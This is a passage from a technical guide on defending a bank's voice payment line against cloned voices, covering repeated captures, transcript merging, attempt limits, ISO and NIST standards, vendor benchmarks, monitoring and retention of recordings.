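| The bank refuses them all | 495 | 5 | 14,900 |
| Second capture, independent 5% errors | 25 | 10 | 10,800 |
| Second capture, persistent causes | 297 | 34 | 40,000 |
| Approval in the app | 25 | 5 | 8,300 |

The spoof column includes the five spoofs that the countermeasure missed the first time. The row for persistent causes assumes that 60% of genuine callers who failed once fail again, and that 30% of the spoofs caught the first time pass the second time. Both rates are invented. At those rates, asking again costs more than two and a half times as much as refusing everyone, mostly because of the roughly 28 extra spoofs that pass.

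At the same rates, a clean second capture doesn't clear a suspicious first one. After a first failure, 40% of genuine callers and 30% of spoofs pass the second capture, so a pass is only 1.33 times as likely from a genuine caller as from a spoof. It adds 0.29 to the log-likelihood ratio, compared with 2.94 for an independent pass. Spoofs make up 16% of all flagged callers, 12.6% of those who pass the second time and 18% of those who fail again. Because the second capture hardly changes the estimate in either direction, the bank should send both groups to the app.

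How to combine the two readings also depends on why the first one failed. If a lorry went past during the first capture and the signal checks measured the noise, the low score was weak evidence, and a clean recording can replace it. If the first capture was clean and still scored low, a better score on the second doesn't explain the low one.

### How alike are two attempts?

There seem to be no published figures for how often a caller who fails speaker verification once will fail again. Wu, Martin and colleagues at NIST, the American standards institute, report that using the same people many times in a speaker recognition test makes the scores dependent, which affects the margin of error. That is good reason to doubt the independence assumption, but the bank still has no number to replace the invented 60%.

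If the bank measures the correlation itself, it can correct the sum. Suppose both scores are calibrated log-likelihood ratios that follow bell curves, with the same spread and the same correlation ρ among genuine callers as among spoofs. The combined ratio is then:

combined = (s₁ + s₂) / (1 + ρ)

Two scores of 3 combine to 6 if the captures are independent and to 3.3 if their correlation is 0.8. At a correlation of 1, they combine to 3, because the second capture only repeats the first.

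Logistic regression can learn a similar weight from pairs of captures. The bank needs pairs from a random sample of callers as well as from flagged ones, since callers who have just failed aren't typical. It also needs test spoofs in which the impostor changes something between attempts, because a weight learned from the same cloned voice played twice will be wrong for an impostor who switches to better software.

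### Merging two transcripts

Transcripts need different methods, because each consists of many words and a capture can be right about the payee and wrong about the amount. The best-known method is ROVER, which Fiscus describes in *A Post-processing System to Yield Reduced Word Error Rates*. It was built to merge the output of several recognisers that had processed the same recording, and it works in three steps:

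1. It aligns the transcripts so that matching words share a slot. If one transcript has no word there, the slot gets a blank.
2. It scores each candidate in a slot as α × (share of votes) + (1 − α) × (confidence).
3. It keeps the highest-scoring candidate in each slot.

Fiscus used ROVER to combine the transcripts of five recognisers from the 1997 round of a public evaluation. The best recogniser got 44.9% of words wrong. The merged transcript had 39.7% of words wrong when ROVER only counted votes and 39.4% when it also used each word's highest confidence score, a difference that may not be meaningful.

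Voting loses most of its value with only two transcripts, because every disagreement is a tie. Ties were common even in an earlier test with three recognisers, where Fiscus had to break 5,320 of them arbitrarily in about 30,000 words. With two captures, the choice between differing words depends on confidence scores, and recognisers often give wrong words high scores.

Blanks are a particular danger. A blank has no confidence score of its own, so Fiscus assigned it a fixed one. In the version that averages confidence, the best settings on the training data were α = 0.2 and 0.8 for a blank. Suppose the first capture gives "do not pay Anna", with a confidence of 0.75 for "not", and the second capture drops the word:

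- "not": 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.70
- blank: 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.80 = 0.74

The merged transcript is "do pay Anna". If two captures disagree about a negation, an amount or a payee, the agent should ask the caller instead of relying on the scores.

The operator can also merge the recogniser's lists of candidates. Say the customer asks for fifteen pounds, and the recogniser gives these probabilities:

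| Amount | First capture | Second capture | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifteen | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.160 |
| Fifty | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Sixteen | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.025 |

"Fifteen" ranked first in neither capture, but multiplying the scores from the two captures gives it the highest product by far. If the three amounts were equally likely beforehand and the errors in the two captures are independent, the probability that "fifteen" is correct is 76%.

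In *Using Multiple Versions of Speech Input in Phone Recognition*, Liberman, Yuan and colleagues pooled the candidate transcriptions from several recordings of the same words, scored every candidate against every recording, and kept the one with the best average score. Adding a second recording cut the share of wrong speech sounds from 14.9% to 6.2% for single words and from 34.3% to 28.4% for sentences. Each further recording helped less. For whole sentences, voting on each sound worked better than choosing one complete candidate, since every candidate may contain errors.

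Those recordings came largely from different speakers, so one person's accent or cold couldn't spoil all of them. A bank that records the same customer twice should expect a smaller gain. Zweig, Bohus and colleagues studied real repeats from a directory service for toll-free numbers in *Structured Models for Joint Decoding of Repeated Utterances* (2008). About 46% of callers repeated their request exactly, and about 72% either did that or made a simple change, such as adding or dropping words at the end. Using these patterns and the list of businesses raised the accuracy of the second attempt from 46.0% to 48.1%. Always picking the best available candidate would have given 56.7%.

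Using a different recogniser for the second reading may help more than improving how the two readings are combined. In *New Methods for the Analysis of Repeated Utterances*, Zweig (2009) studied a mobile search service in which people spoke the names of businesses. The service's own recogniser got 59.0% of ordinary requests right but only 31.2% of requests in a series of repeats. The 31.2% isn't the success rate of a second try, because it includes the first attempts, many of which people repeated because they had failed. A separately trained backup got 64.1% of ordinary requests right and 49.6% of those in a series of repeats. Its lead therefore grew from 5 percentage points to 18 on the requests that were hard for the first recogniser. Combining the repeats as well added only about two points.

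When people in that study repeated themselves, the right answer had been missing from the first list of candidates about 82% of the time. They had seen the list on their screens, so they had little reason to repeat a request if the answer was there. Telephone callers don't see the list, so when they repeat a request, the first list probably contains the right answer more often.

### Updating beliefs from turn to turn

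Belief updating extends the same idea to a whole conversation. The system keeps a probability for each thing the caller might want and revises it after every turn. Williams (2012), in *Challenges and opportunities for state tracking in statistical spoken dialog systems*, gives the formula:

b′(s) = k × Σᵤ P(u | sound) × P(u | s, question) × b(s)

Here b(s) is the old probability that the caller wants s, and b′(s) is the new one. The sum runs over every utterance u the caller might have made. An utterance gets more weight the better it fits the sound and the more likely someone who wanted s would be to say it in reply to that question. The constant k makes the probabilities add up to 1.

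This formula treats each capture as independent evidence. If a customer's accent makes the recogniser give "fifty" 0.6 and "fifteen" 0.4 every time she says "fifteen", the combined probability of the wrong amount rises from 60% after one capture to 69% after two and 77% after three.

Williams found this problem in two versions of a public telephone service for Pittsburgh bus times, which together took about 1,800 calls. One caller asked twice for route "sixty one a". The recogniser's best guess was "sixty one" the first time. The second time, it got the route right and put "sixty one" in second place. Because "sixty one" had been near the top both times, the updated belief ranked it first, and the system's answer was worse than the second capture alone would have given.

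Williams examined 125 cases in which combining lists across turns made the answer worse. Repeated recognition errors caused 107 of them (86%). Overall, belief updating changed accuracy by −3.8 to +8.6 percentage points, depending on the question and the version of the service.

The starting probabilities also matter. The first version of the service assumed that places with more bus stops were more popular, which underrated the airport because it has only one, busy stop. The second version used records of real requests, and it identified places more accurately. A bank can base its starting probabilities on a customer's past payments, but this will make a new payee seem less likely even when the customer has named one clearly.

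When a caller rejects a reading, giving it a very low probability is safer than giving it zero, because the caller can still recover from a confusing question. Zweig, Bohus and colleagues recommend zero for rejected readings, while keeping those that merely had low confidence. But in the bus service, a caller who said "today" on a Friday might answer no to "Did you say Friday?", and the system would then treat the right day as impossible.

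A system can also learn the update from data. In *Constructing Accurate Beliefs in Spoken Dialog Systems*, Bohus and Rudnicky (2005) report that a trained model clearly outperformed the usual hand-written rules for revising confidence after the caller responds to a confirmation. In *The Dialog State Tracking Challenge*, Williams, Raux and colleagues (2013) gave researchers 15,000 dialogues on which to compare methods.

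Many current voice agents have no explicit beliefs. They keep the conversation in a language model's context, and the model combines the turns as it learned to in training. In the tests by Ray and Barres, such agents checked many wrong values but often kept the error or introduced a new one. For payments, it is safer for ordinary software to store each amount and payee the recogniser proposed, along with what the caller confirmed or rejected, so that the language model can't reuse a rejected value unnoticed.

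### Settling one digit of an account number

Some disagreements have an answer that doesn't depend on confidence. Suppose a customer reads out an eight-digit account number twice, and the two captures differ in the fourth digit:

- first capture: 4715 9025
- second capture: 4719 9025

"Five" and "nine" sound alike on a telephone line. Suppose the bank's numbers end in a Luhn check digit, as payment card numbers do. To test a number, the system doubles every second digit, starting with the one to the left of the check digit, and subtracts 9 from any result above 9. It then adds the resulting digits to the unchanged ones, including the check digit. The total for a valid number is a multiple of 10.

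- 4715 9025: 8 + 7 + 2 + 5 + 9 + 0 + 4 + 5 = 40, valid
- 4719 9025: 8 + 7 + 2 + 9 + 9 + 0 + 4 + 5 = 44, invalid

If the other seven digits are correct, the first capture is correct. The Luhn method catches every single-digit error, so two numbers that differ in only one digit can't both be valid.

Correlated errors can still lead the system to choose a wrong number. If both captures got another digit wrong in the same way, the number with the correct fourth digit will fail the check-digit test. The number with the wrong fourth digit will pass by chance about one time in nine, and the system will then choose it with confidence. The test also can't detect fraud, because a thief's account number has a valid check digit too. The agent should therefore still read the number back and check the name on the account.

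### When the difference itself is suspicious

Two captures of one honest request should differ slightly. A large difference that nothing in the call explains is itself evidence that the request may not be honest, so the bank should check for one before merging the captures.

If the speaker embeddings of the two captures don't match, an impostor may have switched off his voice converter to do a task it couldn't handle, or a different person may have started speaking for an honest reason. Whispering also changes the embedding, so if the bank challenges a speaker to whisper, it needs to compare the captures with a method tested on whispered speech.

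The channel (bandwidth, background noise or codec) may change between captures. The bank hopes for such a change if it has just asked the caller to move or turn off the speakerphone. If it asked for nothing and the room echo vanishes, someone may have begun to inject audio. If the caller says he has gone indoors but the same car horn sounds at the same point in his sentence in both captures, he is probably playing a file.

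A recogniser can easily confuse "fifteen" and "fifty", but it is much less likely to turn "pay Anna" into a transfer to an account the customer has never used. If the two readings differ this much, the caller may have changed her mind, or crafted sound in the room may have altered one of the captures. The agent should treat the second reading as a new request with its own checks, not as a correction of the first.

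Captures can also be too similar. Nobody says a sentence twice with exactly the same timing, so if the lengths of all the words and pauses match almost perfectly, the second capture is probably the same recording again.

The bank also has to avoid taking the payment request from one capture and the confirmation of identity from the other. If music in the room added a false instruction to the first capture, a clean recording of the customer saying "yes, it's me" shows that she is there, but not that she asked for the payment. The customer has to repeat the amount and payee in the second capture, and the bank should act only on the details from that capture.

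### Limiting attempts and feedback

At the 5% error rate, an impostor would have a 23% chance of getting through at least once in five independent attempts and a 40% chance in ten.

In July 2025, NIST (2025) issued a new edition of SP 800-63B-4, its authentication guideline for American federal agencies. Private banks don't have to follow it. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* states, "Biometric comparison based on voice SHALL NOT be used." An agency could still use speech recognition to find out what a caller wants, but it could not use the sound of the voice to establish who is calling.

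For the biometrics that it does allow, such as fingerprints and faces, NIST sets these limits:

| | Without attack detection | With attack detection that meets the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Consecutive failures before delays begin | 5 | 10 |
| Delay before each further attempt | At least 30 seconds | At least 30 seconds |
| Consecutive failures before the biometric is disabled | 50 | 100 |

Attack detection here means detecting fakes presented to the sensor. NIST calls the limits upper bounds and lets agencies set lower ones. It also notes that thresholds are usually set more to keep strangers out than to avoid mistaken rejections, since repeating the measurement or using another method can often fix a mistaken rejection.

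A bank shouldn't copy these numbers for a voice line. NIST permits biometrics only alongside a physical authenticator, such as a registered phone, and requires that they wrongly match a stranger in at most one comparison in 10,000. At that rate, a stranger making five independent attempts has a 0.05% chance of being accepted. Deliberate fakes are harder to stop, and NIST recommends that fewer than 7% of them succeed. At exactly 7%, someone making ten independent attempts would have a 52% chance of succeeding at least once. A voice line without the physical authenticator would have little else to stop an impostor.

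A more sensible limit for the bank is one repeat capture after a low countermeasure score, followed by a change of channel. Captures that fail because of noise can have a separate, higher limit, but the bank also needs a cap on the total, because an impostor can make noise on purpose to get another try. NIST doesn't let a new one-time code reset the count of failures, and a new challenge shouldn't reset it either.

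The bank has to keep the count for each account across calls, or the impostor can hang up and start again. But then anyone could lock a customer out by failing repeatedly in her name, so when an account reaches the limit, the bank should turn off voice for that account and leave the app, the branch and the other channels open. An impostor could still open his own account and practise on it, so the bank should also look for accounts with an unusual number of failures.

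NIST's rules also affect the change of channel. NIST no longer accepts having people compare codes in two places and press "approve", because attackers send repeated requests until the victim approves one to make them stop. The customer has to transfer a code from one channel to the other. For example, the bank's agent could read out six digits for her to type into the app, which would display the amount and payee next to the code. NIST still doesn't consider such codes resistant to phishing, because a fraudster can persuade someone to enter one.

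What the bank tells a caller who fails matters as much as how often he can try. It can safely mention noise or a cut-off sentence, because an honest caller can fix these and they reveal nothing about the spoof detector. It shouldn't disclose which check failed or the detector's score, since an impostor could use the score to tell whether each small change to his software has helped, even if every attempt fails.

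The agent's behaviour can also reveal the result. If the agent asks for a whisper only after a low score, an impostor can infer from the request that the countermeasure has flagged him. The bank can avoid this by setting the same challenge for every large payment to a new payee. It can also challenge a small random share of other callers, which gives it the pairs of captures it needs to measure how often people fail twice.

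## Testing the whole procedure and monitoring it in use

A countermeasure that accepts 5% of spoofs can be part of a procedure that accepts a third of them, and a test of single captures would measure only the 5%. In the earlier example with persistent causes, a second capture raised the share of impostors accepted to about 34%.

The bank should therefore test sessions. A session is everything one person does to get one request carried out, including repeats, challenges, app approvals, conversations with staff, and calling back after hanging up. Four figures describe the results:

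- attack success: the share of attack sessions in which the impostor gets what he wanted, by any route, within the permitted attempts;
- completion: the share of genuine speakers who get their request carried out, with anyone who gives up counted as a failure;
- extra time: the delay that the checks add for genuine speakers;
- referrals: the share of sessions that end up with a person.

A bank that reports only some of these measures can make a bad procedure look good. Suppose 34 of every 100 impostors pass within two attempts and the bank sends the other 66 to its staff. If the staff believe 20% of them, about 13 more succeed, which brings the total to 47, but a bank that stops counting after the second attempt would report only 34. An average can also hide long delays. If 5% of callers are asked to repeat and each loses 20 seconds, the average delay across all callers is one second, so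 the bank should also report the delay for the callers it asked to repeat.

### What ISO/IEC 30107-3 measures

The main standard for testing defences against fake biometrics is ISO/IEC 30107-3. Its second edition is ISO's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection — Part 3* (2023). It calls fakes made by the same method a species and defines two basic error rates:

- The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks from one species that the detector classifies as bona fide. This is a false acceptance rate for each kind of fake.
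- The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of bona fide presentations that the detector classifies as attacks, which is the false rejection rate.

ISO gives an example of why each species needs its own figure. One system catches every fake from nine species and none from a tenth, so it catches 90% overall. Another catches 85% of the fakes from each species. The first has the better average, but an attacker who discovers the tenth species gets past it every time. The standard therefore defines a version of APCER for the most successful species available to an attacker with given skills and resources. If the tenth species is available, that figure is 100% for the first system and 15% for the second.

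For a system that also checks identity, the impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR) is the share of fakes from one species that the whole system accepts. The 2023 edition adds a measure that sums this rate and the false rejection rate. In the earlier example, a countermeasure followed by speaker verification accepted 4% of clones and rejected 7.9% of genuine callers, so the sum is 11.9%. This measure gives the two errors equal weight, which is wrong for a bank.

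The 2023 standard allows an attack to be either a single attempt or a transaction with several attempts, so a buyer has to ask which one a laboratory counted. It excludes attacks made away from the capture device, including injection attacks. Biometric Update's *ISO biometric injection attack detection standard on the way* reported in February 2025 that a separate standard for injection was planned, and a first working draft followed that April. The 2023 standard defines a measure for the system's processing time, but not for the time callers lose or the share of callers sent to a person.

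A tester conforms to the ISO standard by planning, running and reporting the test as required, whatever accuracy the detector reaches. ISO warns that error rates measured on one set of fakes may not apply to another, and that a second laboratory may not get the same rates.

### A test plan

1. Fix the models, thresholds, prompts and attempt limits before the test. If the bank changes any of them after seeing the results, it needs new test data.
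2. Test generators that the countermeasure hasn't trained on, including old ones. Hong and colleagues warn that many studies pool fakes from several generators and split them at random, so the same generators appear in training and testing.
3. Add new speakers and languages, with genuine speech as well as fakes in each language.
4. Add new codecs, rooms and headsets. *Bona fide Cross Testing Reveals Weak Spot in Audio Deepfake Detection Systems* uses nine types of genuine speech, because most collections have little variety. According to a summary of *AUDDT*, a widely used detector often mistook harmless traces of neural codecs and speech enhancement for fakery.
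5. Send each kind of fake through a loudspeaker and by injection.
6. Bring in attackers who know the checks. They should practise, choose their best method, and then run the sessions that count, with permission to change software before the retry.
7. Break down the results by speaker group.

Steps 2 to 5 change one condition at a time to show what causes a failure. The bank then has to test the conditions together, because Hong and colleagues found in their experiment that a new generator and new speakers did more damage together than either did alone.

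Six generators, three codecs and two points of entry make 36 combinations, so at 300 sessions each the bank would need 10,800 sessions. It can first run automated tests on single captures, which take less work, to find the worst few combinations, and then run full sessions on those.

### How many sessions are enough

Suppose testers run 300 independent attack sessions and none succeeds. If the true success rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives the upper limit of a 95% confidence bound:

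p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099

So the success rate could still be as high as about 1%. With no successes, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of sessions, so the bank needs about 3,000 sessions to lower it to 0.1%. One success in 300 sessions raises the limit to 1.6%, and three raise it to 2.6%.

The sessions also have to be independent. If the testers cloned only ten voices and used each in 30 sessions, all 30 results for a voice may be the same. In the worst case, the test contains only ten independent results, and the limit is 26%. Counting each retry as a separate session is the same mistake. Even 300 independent sessions support a claim only about the kinds of attack the testers tried.

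### Results by speaker group

*Gender Fairness in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) notes that detection studies usually report overall accuracy or an EER, neither of which shows how error rates differ between groups.

In *SCDF*, Staněk, Srna and colleagues (2025) tested five detectors on speeches by 50 members of the European Parliament and clones of their voices. The equal error rate (EER) was highest for speakers aged 70 or over with four of the five detectors. With one detector it was 9.2% for speakers under 40 and 16.7% for those 70 or over, and with another it was 12.3% and 20.3%. German was the hardest of the five languages for three detectors. Four detectors had a higher EER for men than for women, although two of the five showed no statistically significant difference between the sexes.

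Staněk and colleagues conclude that detectors are more likely to miss fakes of older speakers, so an older customer may have less protection against a clone of her voice. They found no significant difference between languages on genuine speech, but they had only 1,250 genuine recordings, compared with 236,000 fakes, so they could easily have missed a difference. With 50 speakers in five age groups, a few unusual voices could also account for much of the age difference.

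Training data explains part of the gap in error rates between men and women. In *What You Train Is What You Get*, Fursule, Nallaguntla and colleagues (2026) trained 384 detectors on different mixes of male and female speech. The gender with less training data had higher error rates on 31 of 32 attacks. Balanced data nearly removed the gap for detectors that used spectrograms, but most of it remained for detectors with a WavLM front end, so a vendor's assurance that its training data is balanced is not enough to rule out a gap. Fursule and colleagues acknowledge that some speakers may have appeared in both training and test data.

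They also report that six ways of adjusting the threshold left the average EER gap at 1.3 percentage points. The gap couldn't have changed, because an EER doesn't depend on the threshold the system uses. The threshold does affect who gets rejected in practice, though. In earlier work, the same team used separate thresholds for men and women and cut the gap in one type of error by 54% to 75%. A bank that did this would have to know or guess each caller's gender.

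The size of the gaps between groups varies from study to study. In *BabelFake* (2026), a test of detectors for fake video with sound, most differences by sex and ethnicity were below four percentage points of AUROC, and the largest was 6.4. *DeepFense* reports severe biases by gender, language and audio quality in some high-performing audio detectors. The bank therefore has to measure its own system. It needs about 1,060 genuine callers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between false rejection rates of 5% and 8%.

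### Reading a vendor's claim

Vendors of fake-audio detectors tend to claim around 99% accuracy, according to Podonos' *Automatic Deepfake Audio Detection Benchmark*, but they choose their own test sets and thresholds. Podonos, a company that evaluates voice AI, started a leaderboard in May 2026 to compare detectors on the same 4,524 English clips, half real and half synthetic.

Neural Defend took first place in the release of 29 October. Three of its employees describe the result in a preprint, Selvarajan, Verma and Singh (2026), in *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark*. These are some of the 28 systems listed:

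| System | Accuracy | Real speech flagged | Fakes missed | Files declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Defend ARCAS 290M | 99.93% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0% |
| deetech.ai | 99.56% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Pindrop | 95.05% | 6.2% | 3.7% | 0% |
| Corsound AI | 87.79% | 1.0% | 23.1% | 14.3% |
| Hive | 83.53% | 2.4% | 30.5% | 0% |
| Reality Defender | 71.27% | 53.7% | 3.6% | 17.2% |

ARCAS made three errors and deetech.ai made 20, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The implications for a bank depend on the data, the generators and the threshold.

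Podonos chose the data and keeps the labels private, which is better than a test designed by the vendor. But the real speech comes from three public collections of people reading English aloud. A vendor might have trained on those recordings or be able to recognise them, so the private labels offer less protection than they seem to. There is no evidence that Neural Defend did either. The company ran its own models and submitted the answers, so a buyer can't confirm that the product on sale produced them. Selvarajan and colleagues disclose this and add that vendors see their results before deciding whether to publish them, so poor results may be missing from the leaderboard.

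Podonos ran three of the 18 commercial entries itself. They rank 9th, 17th and 18th, which may be because they are among the oldest entries. Commercial ties also matter. Resemble AI is on the leaderboard and makes Chatterbox, one of the generators in the test. It has also used Podonos to evaluate a version of Chatterbox.

The fakes come from about 25 generators, including ElevenLabs and F5-TTS, but Podonos hasn't published the full list. The October release still has 4,524 clips, so the generators probably date from May or earlier. Nine of the ten open-source detectors scored between 48% and 63%, where guessing would give 50%. Selvarajan and colleagues blame outdated training data, but Podonos' *Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* reported in June that newer models trained on ASVspoof 5 did no better than the older ones.

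The Podonos leaderboard uses each system's default threshold, so a badly chosen threshold can make a good detector look useless, as happened to team T45 in ASVspoof 5. The open-source detector NII AntiDeepfake flagged 0.4% of real speech and missed 58.6% of fakes. It might do much better with another threshold, but Podonos doesn't report its equal error rate (EER), which would help show whether this is true.

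Spoofs are also much rarer in real calls than in this test. With Pindrop's error rates and the 1% share of spoofs assumed earlier, only 14% of the calls a bank flagged would be spoofs. Podonos has made versions of the clips with telephone codecs, which are more relevant to a bank, but hadn't published results for them by the October release.

Marketing pages often leave out such details. Resemble AI says in *Audio deepfake detection benchmark results how 8 systems performed in 2026* that it ranked first, which was true in May but no longer by September. In *Independently benchmarked as the leader in accuracy and cost efficiency*, on Aurigin AI's website, Sennhauser writes that the company's detector "leads the field" in accuracy on the Podonos test, although it didn't lead any of the five releases.

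Modulate's *Deepfake Detection* (2026) is more careful. It claims first place on another leaderboard, Speech DF Arena, but gives the date and warns that the ranking may change. It also shows that Resemble AI and Hiya swap second and third place depending on whether the leaderboard averages the EERs of 14 datasets or pools all the scores.

Podonos advises buyers to test products on their own traffic. A bank, for example, can record consenting customers on its own lines, clone some of their voices with recent generators, and send the clips to the vendor's live service without labels. The bank should agree on the threshold with the vendor beforehand and count any declined clips as unresolved.

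### Monitoring the system in use

Once the system is running, the bank should compare each week's scores and repeat rates with those from a period it has checked. In the example of 10,000 calls, the countermeasure flags 590. Random variation would usually keep the weekly count between about 540 and 640, so 700 flags is a reason to investigate. Breaking the count down by app version, handset and type of line helps distinguish a faulty update from a surge in attacks.

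A fall in the number of flags needs as much attention as a rise. An update that raises every score will let more spoofs through, and customers won't complain about being accepted too easily. The bank can catch this by sending a few test spoofs through the live service each week, using accounts with no real money and the voices of employees who have agreed to it.

The bank also has to audit accepted calls, because reviewing only flagged ones will never reveal the spoofs that the countermeasure missed. With five spoofs among 9,410 unflagged calls, a random audit of 300 has about a 15% chance of including even one. The bank should therefore check more of the large payments to new payees, and a smaller random sample of everything else. Listening isn't enough, since people judged ordinary speech barely better than chance in the *PITCH* study. The auditor should ask the customer, through a known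 channel, whether she made the request.

Fraud reports arrive late because a customer may not notice a fraudulent payment for weeks. Suppose the bank knows of eight September frauds by the start of October and 17 by the start of November. Comparing the eight with June's complete total would make September look better than it was. The bank should compare months at the same age, for example 30 days after each one ends. It also needs to follow up refused calls, or it will never learn which of those callers were genuine.

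| Failure | How it shows itself |
|---|---|
| The countermeasure misses a new generator | Test spoofs start to pass, or customers report fraud on calls with good scores |
| An app update makes genuine speech look fake | Flags rise on one app version, and most of those callers pass another check |
| An update makes the threshold too lenient | Flags fall and more test spoofs pass |
| Impostors exploit the retry | More callers fail on clean audio and then pass, or one phone fails on several accounts |
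| The recogniser gets worse | Customers correct more amounts and payees at read-back |
| The system serves one group badly | That group has more repeats, hang-ups and referrals |
| Staff wave callers through | Some employees approve far more failed callers than others |
| The countermeasure stops working | Scores are missing or identical |

When scores drift, the bank can refit the calibration using recent calls with confirmed labels and fakes from current generators. The calls should include a random sample as well as flagged ones. The bank should then repeat the earlier tests, including those with old attacks, before changing the live threshold. Recalibrating automatically on unlabelled calls is risky because an impostor who makes many calls could gradually shift what the system treats as normal.

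### Keeping voice recordings

Audits and recalibration need stored recordings, but clear recordings of customers' speech are also ideal for cloning their voices. The bank has to limit what it keeps and who can use it.

Under European and British data protection law, a call recording is personal data. Biometric data used to identify someone uniquely, such as a voice embedding, belongs to a special category with stricter conditions, which organisations often meet by getting explicit consent. In 2019 the British regulator ordered the tax authority, HMRC, to delete about five million voice records that it held without such consent. These laws set no fixed retention period, but an organisation has to justify the one it chooses.

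Illinois has a more specific law, the Biometric Information Privacy Act, which covers voiceprints. A company must get a written release before collecting them and publish a retention schedule. It must destroy them once they have served their purpose, or within three years of the person's last contact with the company, whichever comes first. Financial institutions covered by a federal privacy law are exempt, but other businesses that verify voices may not be.

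The bank can set retention periods by purpose. If nearly all its fraud reports arrive within 90 days, it could delete most audio after that and keep recordings from disputed calls until the dispute ends. Scores, codec names and outcomes take little space and are often enough for monitoring drift, although they remain personal data while they are linked to a customer. The bank should delete a customer's embeddings when she closes her account or withdraws consent. The same deadlines must apply to backups and the vendor's copies, and the contract should specify whether the vendor may train on the calls.
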